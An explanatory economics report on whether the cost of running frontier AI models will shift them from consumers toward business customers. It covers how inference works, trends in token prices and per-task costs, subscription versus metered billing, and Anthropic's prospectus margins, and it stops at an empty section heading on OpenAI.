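# Will inference costs push frontier AI away from consumers and toward enterprise use?

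## What would it mean for frontier AI to move away from consumers?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them and sell access to them. Individuals use chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on free plans or personal subscriptions. Organisations buy accounts for their staff or connect their own software to a model through an interface called an API, and they mostly pay for the amount they use. Every use costs the AI company money, and the two groups cover that cost so differently that companies may come to steer their strongest models toward businesses. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates the world's supply of AI computing, suggests that the largest models could go to productive work such as coding while everyday users shift to smaller, cheaper ones. This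 would change what the public can do with AI, and could also change who sees the models fail and who can press the companies to fix them.

### What happens when a model answers

Ordinary software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, and a word processor installed on a laptop runs on the buyer's own machine. A frontier model runs in a data centre, where each answer occupies the AI company's chips for a while. Engineers use the term "inference" for running a trained model to answer a request, as opposed to training it.

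Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens (words or parts of words) in parallel and store intermediate results for each one in a working memory called the KV cache. During decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another full pass through the model and another read of the cache. The cost of decode therefore grows with the length of the answer and the amount of text in the cache (*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, 2026).

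Sharing keeps this affordable. Epoch AI worked through the case of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack has to move all of them from memory to the processors for every decode step. Over a 1,000-token answer that takes 868 milliseconds, whether the rack serves one person or several hundred. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares it to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. The KV cache allows no such saving, because each user has a separate one. For a batch of B users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, Epoch AI's simplified model gives a total time of roughly

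T = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds.

A lone user ties up the rack for about 870 milliseconds. In a batch of 870 users, each accounts for 1.5 milliseconds of rack time, and adding more users beyond that no longer lowers the cost per user. In *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a rough rental price of $2 per chip per hour, or four cents a second for the rack. At that price, an answer costs about 3.5 cents for the lone user and about six thousandths of a cent for each user in the batch.

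These numbers are idealised. When Epoch AI calibrated its model against real benchmarks, its estimate of what a rack can produce fell by more than a third, and the group guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is considerably larger than Kimi K2.6. Even so, a short chat answer probably costs well under a cent. Heavy use can cost much more. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps and uses tools to finish a task, repeatedly sends long inputs. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of recent Nvidia chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs, so each output token takes forty times the capacity when the input is long. This difference between light and heavy users matters more to the economics of a subscription than the cost of a typical answer.

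### Who bears the cost of heavy use

On a free plan, the AI company bears the full cost of inference, and its main protection is a cap on use. Anthropic treats this cost as a way of finding customers. It books the computing that free users consume under sales and marketing, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (roughly, "After reading the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"), a 2026 article about the company's stock-market prospectus by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark).

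With advertising, the user still pays nothing, and advertisers pay the company according to how many advertisements people see or click, while its costs depend on tokens. A user who asks many short questions may raise both income and costs, but one who starts a single long task raises costs while seeing few advertisements, and the company absorbs the difference. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* noted in June 2026 that Anthropic, for one, is not building an advertising network.

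A flat-rate plan has a fixed monthly price and a usage limit. The company does well from subscribers with low utilisation, the share of the limit that they use, and can lose money on those who come close to it, so light users in effect help pay for heavy ones. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported paying the two companies $100 a month each and using, over thirty days, tokens that would have cost $2,180 at API prices, more than ten times the subscription price. API prices include the seller's margin, so the companies did not necessarily lose the $1,980 difference.

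Under per-token billing, the customer pays for heavy use, which increases the AI company's revenue but also the customer's bill. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as entering "sticker shock", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

The contrast between metered businesses and flat-rate consumers is recent and still incomplete. Anthropic's enterprise plan used to include a typical workday's use in the price of a seat. Willison recounts that the company then switched to $20 per seat per month plus usage at API prices, which its spokesperson dated to November 2025, and that OpenAI had made a similar change for its coding agent, Codex, by late April 2026. Microsoft has been slower. It planned to make usage-based billing the default for new Microsoft 365 Copilot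 Business subscriptions bought through resellers, but postponed the change again, to early 2027, after the resellers objected (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*).

Business users are not all heavy users either. Those on Anthropic's enterprise plan who do not code spend under $75 a month on average, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The top 5% of enterprise users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about twenty times as much. Many individuals pay more than $75 a month for a personal plan.

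### Where consumer use ends

Consumer use is use by individuals on free, advertising-funded or personal subscription plans. Enterprise use is use that an organisation pays for, through staff accounts or software that calls the model. The plan determines the category regardless of what the person uses it for, which produces some awkward cases.

A freelancer who works all day on a personal plan counts as a consumer, and so does Willison, who did $2,180 worth of coding. Anthropic calls such subscribers "prosumers", but according to 极客公园 it reports their fees together with those from business subscriptions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total comes from individuals.

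Employees also commonly do company work on personal accounts. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* cites data from Ramp, a firm that tracks business expenses, showing that 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal plans. Employers pay for these accounts, but the usage limits, contract terms and choice of models are the same as for consumers. It makes sense to count them as consumer use, since any restriction on personal plans would affect them too. Ramp's figure presumably misses employees who pay for their accounts themselves.

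When consumers use an app built on an API, their use counts as enterprise use. If a language-tutoring app calls a frontier model, the AI company's customer is the app maker, which pays per token, even though a schoolchild may be typing the questions. If the app maker charges its users a flat fee, it takes on the risk that heavy users will cost more than they pay. These intermediaries can be large customers. Willison cites a report from August 2025 that two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue, which was then $4 billion. Intermediaries also let individuals use a model that no personal plan includes, provided the app maker can afford the tokens.

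### What would count as moving away

The phrase can describe three quite different developments, and people often offer evidence for one as if it established another.

Consumers could lose access to the best models altogether. Showing this would require a model that businesses can buy but that no personal plan includes at any price, for longer than a staggered launch would explain. Inference costs would also have to be the reason, since a company might instead withhold a model because it is dangerous or because a government has intervened.

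Consumers could also get the best models later, or in smaller amounts. The evidence would be the number of days between the business and consumer releases, and how much use the same monthly fee buys from year to year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours, which is consistent with this shift. Complaints about limits are weaker evidence. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* reported that subscribers were annoyed when OpenAI moved to merge the limits for ChatGPT and Codex in November 2026, but what each subscriber loses depends on the size of the merged allowance and how they had divided their use. Epoch AI also expects the small, cheap models of the near future to match today's frontier quickly. Consumers could then have better AI every year and still fall further behind the best available, so their models have to be compared with the frontier on the same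 date.

The mildest possibility is that consumers keep their access but their share of revenue and of companies' attention shrinks. This would show in company accounts, hiring and product plans. According to Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers paying by usage. In May, Willison classed roughly a third of OpenAI's 703 open jobs, and 27% of Anthropic's 390, as enterprise sales and support. These figures don't mean that consumers have lost anything, because a consumer business can grow every year and still become a smaller part of the whole if sales to businesses grow faster.

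Google and Meta are still competing for consumers on price, which is some evidence against a move away from them. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month and Meta launched its first paid tiers, starting at $7.99. But a cheap plan may come with a weaker model or a tight usage limit, so consumers could get less access to frontier models even as prices fall.

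### Three causes and what they predict

The usual explanation for such a move is the cost of serving users. Axios argues that low-cost subscriptions are among the most heavily subsidised, that the company selling them effectively loses money on each complex query, and that stock-market investors will force prices up. Its evidence does not fully support these claims, because it relies largely on company-wide losses, which include the cost of training. The same article also reports a margin of about 40% for Anthropic in 2025.

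Scarce computing capacity is a separate cause. In the Dwarkesh interview, Pope compares a rack to a railway, with a batch leaving about every 20 milliseconds carrying whatever requests are ready, even if it is half empty. Adding a request to a half-empty batch costs the company almost nothing. When the batch is full, an extra request displaces another, so serving it has an opportunity cost, which is what that capacity would have earned in its best alternative use. The remaining cause is that businesses will pay more.

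An invented example shows why these are worth keeping apart. Suppose an hour on a rack costs the company $150 and brings in $200 from consumers or $600 from businesses.

- If the cost rises to $250, the company loses money on consumers. It will raise their fees, tighten their limits or drop the heaviest users, even while other racks stand idle.
- If the cost stays at $150 but every rack is full, consumers still pay their way. Yet each hour they use forgoes $400 of revenue, so the company squeezes them anyway, until it has more racks than businesses want.
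- If the cost stays at $150 and there are racks to spare, the company gains by serving both groups. It will put its sales staff and engineers where the $600 is. Its one motive for restricting consumers is to stop businesses from buying the $200 plan, so one would expect it to hold back the features that businesses need, and cheaper or more plentiful chips would not change its mind.

In practice, the causes overlap. More efficient inference both lowers the cost of an answer and frees capacity. A chip shortage raises rental prices, which raises the cost of serving for any company that has to rent more. Contracts affect when each cause matters. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing while its customers can leave whenever they like. Chips under contract cost about the same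 whether they are busy or idle, so over a few months the company's choice of whom to serve should depend mainly on scarcity and price. The cost of serving should matter more when it decides how much capacity to buy next. Anthropic states in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds the computing it has, but it does not disclose how it divides that computing between consumers and businesses.

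## Is it getting cheaper to run a frontier model?

Last year's best results have become much cheaper to get. But using today's best model isn't necessarily getting cheaper, because a new frontier model may do far more computing for each answer than the one it replaces.

Most of the evidence concerns prices, because AI companies rarely disclose what a token costs them to produce. Prices include the seller's margin, so they can fall because competition has cut that margin or because computing has become more efficient. Only the second weakens the argument that running costs will push consumers out, because the company can then serve the same users with fewer chips. When competition cuts the margin, the company earns less on each user and has more reason to ration use.

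### How fast the price of a given ability falls

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 Epoch AI study of prices on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch picked scores that well-known models had reached, such as GPT-4's. For each score, it went through later models in order of release and kept each one that matched or beat the score at a lower price per token than any earlier model that had done so. It then fitted a line to the logarithms of those prices to get the yearly rate of decline.

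The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score on this test fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the benchmarks and scores Epoch AI studied, the annual factor ranged from 9 to 900, with a median of 50.

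That median is an unreliable guide to the present. The published trends rest on 36 distinct prices, and Epoch AI accepted a trend with as few as four points. Its data end in February 2025, and the steepest falls began after January 2024, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. It also left out reasoning models, whose price per token is a poor measure of what an answer costs because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

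Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got around this problem by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by the cheapest available price, with data from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted the equation

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where the logit is a transformation that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. For their main estimate, the MIT group dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The price then fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME, a test of competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, the factor was 4.7, but with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32. The coding data are thus compatible with no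 fall at all.

Open-weight models help separate cost from price. Their parameters are free to download, so anyone with the hardware can sell access to them, and competition should keep prices close to the cost of the computing. In the same study, open-weight prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science test and 4.7 on the mathematics test, which suggests that the cost of a fixed ability fell by a factor of somewhat less than five a year. The remaining factor of 2.5 in mathematics may come from sellers accepting thinner margins. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and more efficient model designs.

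*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts that estimate, 3.22 for science questions with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and notes that it is much lower than other measures of efficiency progress. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell more slowly, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. The models in each tier presumably improved over that time, so these rates understate how fast the price of a fixed level of ability fell.

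Costs appear to be still falling rapidly with more recent models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship from less than three months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. This is one comparison between two models from the same company, so it isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate of decline.

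### What companies charge for their best models

Gundlach and colleagues also followed the models that set a new record on each test, and found that the price of running the record-holder rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year. They explain that if tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Their data include only five to seven frontier models per test, so it is more certain that the price rose than how fast it did.

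List prices per token have changed much less than this. The figures below for OpenAI's December 2025 models come from ScriptByAI, a site that collects prices from the companies' own pages. Anthropic's earlier price is inferred from the cost-management firm Finout's report that Claude Fable 5 launched at $10 for input and $50 for output, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

| Seller | Earlier model | Input / output, per million tokens | Model in December 2026 | Input / output, per million tokens |
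|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main model | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | $1.75 / $14 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| OpenAI, premium model | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | $21 / $168 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 (before Fable 5) | $5 / $25 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon (to November 30, 2026) | $2 / $10 | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 / $20 |

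Whether OpenAI's best model has become more expensive depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-6.2 Astra's output costs nearly three times as much as GPT-5.2's did, but less than a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 Pro's. Customers who use OpenAI's main model pay about what they paid a year ago for a much newer version. Anthropic's customers had to pay twice as much to upgrade to Fable 5, but the company has since cut the price by a fifth, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

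Prices don't always track the cost of running a model. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models became twice as expensive on December 1. Google had labelled the earlier rates introductory from the start. Its cost of serving a token presumably did not double that day, so at least one of the two prices is a poor guide to that cost. OpenAI's price list also marked the $4 and $20 rates for GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional, lasting at least until November 21.

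### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

What a customer pays for a finished piece of work depends on three things:

cost per task = tokens per attempt × price per token × number of attempts.

This is the customer's cost. To measure the AI company's own cost, we need to know what it spends to produce each token instead of the price per token.

At a flat price of $10 per million tokens, a short chat of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, and an agent task that uses a million tokens costs $10. If the price falls tenfold, the agent task still costs $1, or 100 times what the chat cost before the cut. A person who moves from chatting to delegating work can therefore become far more expensive to serve even as tokens get much cheaper.

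The cost of completing a task also depends on how many attempts it takes. If an agent succeeds half the time, and the user can tell when it has failed and runs it again, a success takes two attempts on average and costs $20 at the original price of $10 per attempt. A weaker model that costs $1 per attempt but succeeds one time in twenty also costs $20 per success. This assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, which favors the weaker model, since some tasks may be beyond its ability.

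Agents use so many tokens partly because they send the whole conversation to the model again at every step. As Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, this makes the bill grow with the square of the session's length. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The final conversation is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 2.55 million tokens of input. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8 per million, that input costs $20.40.

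Caching removes most of this expense. The company keeps the KV cache between steps and charges less for rereading text already in it. At Astra's rate of $0.40 per million cached tokens, the 2.45 million repeated tokens cost $0.98 and the 100,000 new ones $0.80. The input bill drops to $1.78, ignoring any extra charge for storing the cache. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, points out that the cached rate fell 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, from $1 to $0.40, compared with 20% for other tokens, and calls this great news for long agent sessions.

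### What makes a token cheaper to produce

In the MIT estimates, better chips account for savings of only about 30% a year. Batching requests also saves money, and prices partly reflect this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 50% discount for the "Batch" and "Flex" services and a doubled rate for fast mode. The company can use requests that can wait to fill half-empty batches, while urgent requests may need smaller batches. Some of the fast-mode premium could equally be extra margin from customers who value speed.

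Quantisation lowers numerical precision by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters fit into 500 gigabytes because each takes up four bits on average. At 16 bits, they would fill two terabytes, and the chips would need four times as long to read them. Engineers cannot repeat this saving many times, since going from four bits to two would only halve the size and might make the model worse. In 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm a16z was likewise less sure about quantisation than about some other sources of savings, where he expected rapid advances.

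A model can also do less work per token. In a mixture-of-experts design, the network contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the open-weight models with the best combinations of price and score use this design, except among the cheapest and weakest models. They suggest the exception arises because each part may need a minimum size to be useful, and because sending tokens to the right parts adds overhead, which matters more in small-scale use. Developers have also trained smaller models on far more text than they once thought worthwhile, which raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of each answer.

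Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's data, compares two OpenAI models on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2, set to low effort, reached the same score with 5 million. That is almost 90% fewer tokens, though the saving in money depends on each model's price per token.

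### What uses up the savings

Developers keep finding ways to use more computing power on a task. Larger models need more computation per token. Long inputs also use up capacity, and OpenAI charges more for them. When a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, the input rate doubles and the output rate rises by 50% for the whole request.

Longer reasoning can have an even larger effect, and users control it through an effort setting. Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at several settings. The drawing cost 12 cents at high effort and 89 cents at the maximum. With GPT-6 Astra, whose tokens cost 25% more, it had cost 18 and 63 cents. The newer model was cheaper at high effort but about 40% more expensive at the maximum. A single drawing is little evidence of average costs, but it shows that a customer who chooses the maximum setting can pay more even when the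 price per token has fallen.

### What agent tasks cost in 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, publishes the average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, which mixes agent work and difficult questions. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on this index. The model had the highest score, 65, and generated 275 million tokens over the whole set, almost four times the median for competing systems. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 for a small fraction of the cost of older flagships, but the last few points on such an index can be very expensive.

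Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives a cost of only $1.67 per task for that model, and $3,013 for the entire run. This figure of $1.67 comes from an older set of tests than the $26.54 figure. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that it had replaced several tests, adding one of real coding work and another of scientific research in which the model operates a computer terminal. The gap between the two figures therefore does not mean that frontier tasks became sixteen times more expensive in the autumn of 2026.

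Comparisons on a single set of tasks are more informative, and they go both ways:

- Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached tokens by 75%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) took this as a sign that frontier reasoning was getting more expensive to run. The other list prices had not changed, so the increase must have come from using more tokens, and that probably did mean more computing for Anthropic.
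- GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding, however, it used a third as many. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the cost per coding task was about the same, with a slightly better score, and less than half that of Claude Fable 5.
- OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam for less than a third of the cost. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it also beat Fable 5.2 for 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to present, and Fable 5.2's excluded nine tasks in which another model had stepped in.

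A 20% price cut cannot account for a saving of more than two thirds, so most of OpenAI's improvement must have come from fewer tokens and cheaper caching. The 2026 data therefore do not show a steady rise in the cost of frontier work. New models have sometimes cost more per task and sometimes much less, and two leading models with the same token prices can cost very different amounts per finished job.

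### Why business bills rise while tokens get cheaper

Rising usage helps to explain why Axios found "sticker shock" among American companies even as prices fell. In Ramp's data on corporate spending, the average price that businesses paid fell from about $10 per million tokens to $2.50 over one year, while total usage kept rising, according to Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026). At those prices, a company that went from 100 million tokens to a billion would have seen its bill rise from $1,000 to $2,500.

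Part of the fall in the average price per token may come from businesses switching from chat to agents rather than from price cuts. Agents send mostly repeated text, which AI companies bill at the low cached rate, so a business that switches pays less per token even if list prices stay the same, though its total bill can still multiply.

Complaints about bills are therefore poor evidence that serving a given request has become more expensive for AI companies. They matter because businesses, too, have limits on what they will spend. O'Shei advises agent developers to call the most expensive models only when cheaper and faster ones fail. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, saying that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. If businesses act on this, much enterprise use will also move to cheaper models, and frontier models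 will be used for a small set of valuable tasks.

### Will the best results go to those who can pay?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, expects access to frontier AI to become less equal. His *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) examines what happens when AI companies improve results by using more computing for each answer instead of relying on larger training runs. A company pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its users, but it pays for extra thinking every time someone asks a question. If the best answers come from long thinking, they will go to people who can afford it each time.

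On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord illustrated the change with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. "I think that era is over," he said, pointing to a new OpenAI tier at ten times the price. In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht also says that access to the world's best models was not very expensive in the earlier period.

Falling prices do not refute this argument, because they concern a fixed level of ability and Ord's point is about the best results at a given moment. They do limit how long the inequality lasts for any particular result. If a task costs C today, a consumer can spend b on it, and the price falls by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is

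t = ln(C / b) / ln(r).

Suppose the task costs $26.54, the average for Fable 5.2, and the consumer can spend 25 cents. If the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the MIT group's range, the consumer will have to wait two to three years. If it falls by a factor of 50 a year, Epoch AI's median, the wait will be a little over a year. By the time the consumer can afford the task, businesses may be using a better model.

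The wait also depends on the task. In mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.10 to test did about as well as $1.00 models had done three months earlier. On the science questions, progress among models below a fixed price had levelled off, and about half of the overall improvement was associated with higher spending. Ord's argument looks much stronger for tasks where better answers require more computing. The MIT group likewise warns that access may concentrate among users and organisations with large budgets if the cost of frontier inference keeps rising.

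Ord (2025) says in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the paper, that the effects depend on whether companies spend the extra computing on answering customers or on training. A company could let a model think at length about many problems and then train its successor to reach the same answers quickly. The long thinking would then be a one-off expense again, shared across all users. The drop from 43 million to 5 million tokens on the mathematics problems is what we would expect if companies were doing this, although other improvements could also have caused it.

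So far, the inequality Ord predicted shows up more in how much people can use a model than in which model they can use. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on both personal and business plans, within usage limits. But $20 at API prices would pay for about 170 of Willison's pelicans at high effort and only 22 at maximum effort. The inequality also need not be between consumers and businesses, since a self-employed lawyer with one difficult case may have better reason to pay for maximum effort than a large company with thousands of routine letters to answer.

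## Where do AI companies' revenue and profit come from?

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from organisations that pay by the token, and serving its paying customers costs a small fraction of what they pay. OpenAI began as a consumer business and has reported much thinner margins. Both companies have lost a lot of money overall, but most of those losses come from research and accounting charges, so they are poor evidence that serving a typical consumer costs more than that consumer pays.

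### Anthropic's results by quarter

The most detailed public accounts of a frontier AI company are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for a planned stock-market listing. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter figures. The figures below come from Parekh's *AI* (2026), Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by the research firm Sacra. Some quarterly figures are the difference between two published totals.

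| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $1.47 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.58 |

The right-hand column includes the computing used to train new models (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost fifteen times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing costs were four times as high. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, after a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first.

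Anthropic then lost $567 million in the third quarter. According to the amendment, this was because it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

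Many headlines carried a much larger figure, Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can turn into shares. These instruments became more valuable as Anthropic's estimated value rose, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year.

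### Who pays Anthropic

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Sacra reports that they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than a tenth.

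About 40 million smaller customers paid the remaining 26%, or about $9.2 billion. That averages $230 each, close to the $240 that a year of Claude Pro costs at $20 a month, though many of these customers must have joined partway through the year. The group also includes small firms and independent developers, so consumers account for an unknown share of the 26%.

More surprisingly, subscription revenue has grown faster than metered revenue. Subscriptions made up 17% of revenue in 2025 and 20% in the first half of 2026, according to 极客公园. Subtracting the first-half figure from Sacra's nine-month total gives about $3.7 billion in subscription revenue for the third quarter, or 22% of that quarter's revenue. Subscriptions brought in more that quarter than in the whole first half, while metered revenue was about the same in both periods.

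Subscriptions grew somewhat faster than metered use in 2026, even though Anthropic had moved its enterprise plan to usage-based billing. Businesses may account for this growth, because the subscription totals include team plans. Still, subscriptions would probably not outgrow metered use at a company that was giving up on them.

### How analysts get to an 85% margin

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and the cost of AI, puts Anthropic's inference margin at 85% and its compute margin at 41%. The two differ in which computing they subtract:

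inference margin = (revenue − computing that serves paying customers) / revenue

compute margin = (revenue − all computing, including training) / revenue

In *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* (roughly, "SemiAnalysis interprets Anthropic's prospectus"), a summary of SemiAnalysis's discussion of the prospectus, 许 warns that neither figure can substitute for the other or for Anthropic's net margin.

Figures in the prospectus provide a check on the 85%. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. A third would be about $3.0 billion, or 18% of the half-year's $16.3 billion in revenue, so the inference margin must have been above 82% if the estimate is right. At a margin of exactly 85%, Anthropic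 would have spent $2.4 billion on serving customers.

Another method compares what a megawatt of computing costs with what it earns. Tunguz's *revenue per megawatt* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who puts the cost at $10 million to $15 million and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million, which implies a margin of 70% to 80%. This estimate adds little independent support because SemiAnalysis is also the source of the 85% figure.

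SemiAnalysis's 41% compute margin is harder to reproduce. After paying for all computing, Anthropic kept 45% of its revenue in the first half and 52% in the second quarter. In the third quarter it kept 42%, based on the calculation in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which used the amendment to put computing at 58 cents per dollar of revenue. That nearly matches SemiAnalysis's figure, but its analysts were speaking on October 27, before the amendment came out, so they presumably used a different period or definition. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter before either document was public. Much of the gap between that 44% and the 85% may come from how analysts treat training, rather than from disagreement about the cost of inference.

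### Are free users included?

Inference costs probably won't push frontier AI away from consumers and toward enterprise use. Anthropic counts free use as a marketing expense, so a margin based on the cost of serving customers excludes the cost of free use. 极客公园 puts Anthropic's total sales and marketing spending at $3.8 billion for the first half, but this also covers advertising, staff and fees to companies that resell Claude. The cost of free users alone is not public.

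We can still put a limit on it. If more than half of the $8.9 billion went to research, less than $4.5 billion remained for all users, paying and free. That gives the following picture for the first half of 2026:

| Costs subtracted from revenue | Amount | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying customers, at SemiAnalysis's margin | $2.4 billion | 85% |
| Computing for all users, including free ones | under $4.5 billion | over 72% |
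| All computing, including research and training | $8.9 billion | 45% |
| All operating expenses | $17.0 billion | −4% |

Anthropic's revenue was more than three and a half times what it spent on inference, even with free users included. That ratio depends on Downing's estimated split, and Anthropic has far fewer free users than OpenAI.

The 85% margin also leaves out what Anthropic pays to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its first-half revenue. You and Bye (2026) explain in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic counts the full price a marketplace customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Suppose a customer pays $1, the marketplace keeps 20 cents and the computing costs 15 cents. Anthropic's method gives a margin of 85%, and OpenAI's gives 81% because it counts only 80 cents as revenue. The choice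 of method matters more for comparing the two companies' revenue than for deciding whether inference is profitable.

These margins are recent. Tunguz gives Anthropic's 2024 gross margin as −94%, meaning the company spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* describes inference margins rising from under 40% to over 70% within months, while the average price per token fell. Newer chips cost more, but they produced so many more tokens that the cost per token fell faster than the price.

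### OpenAI's thinner margins

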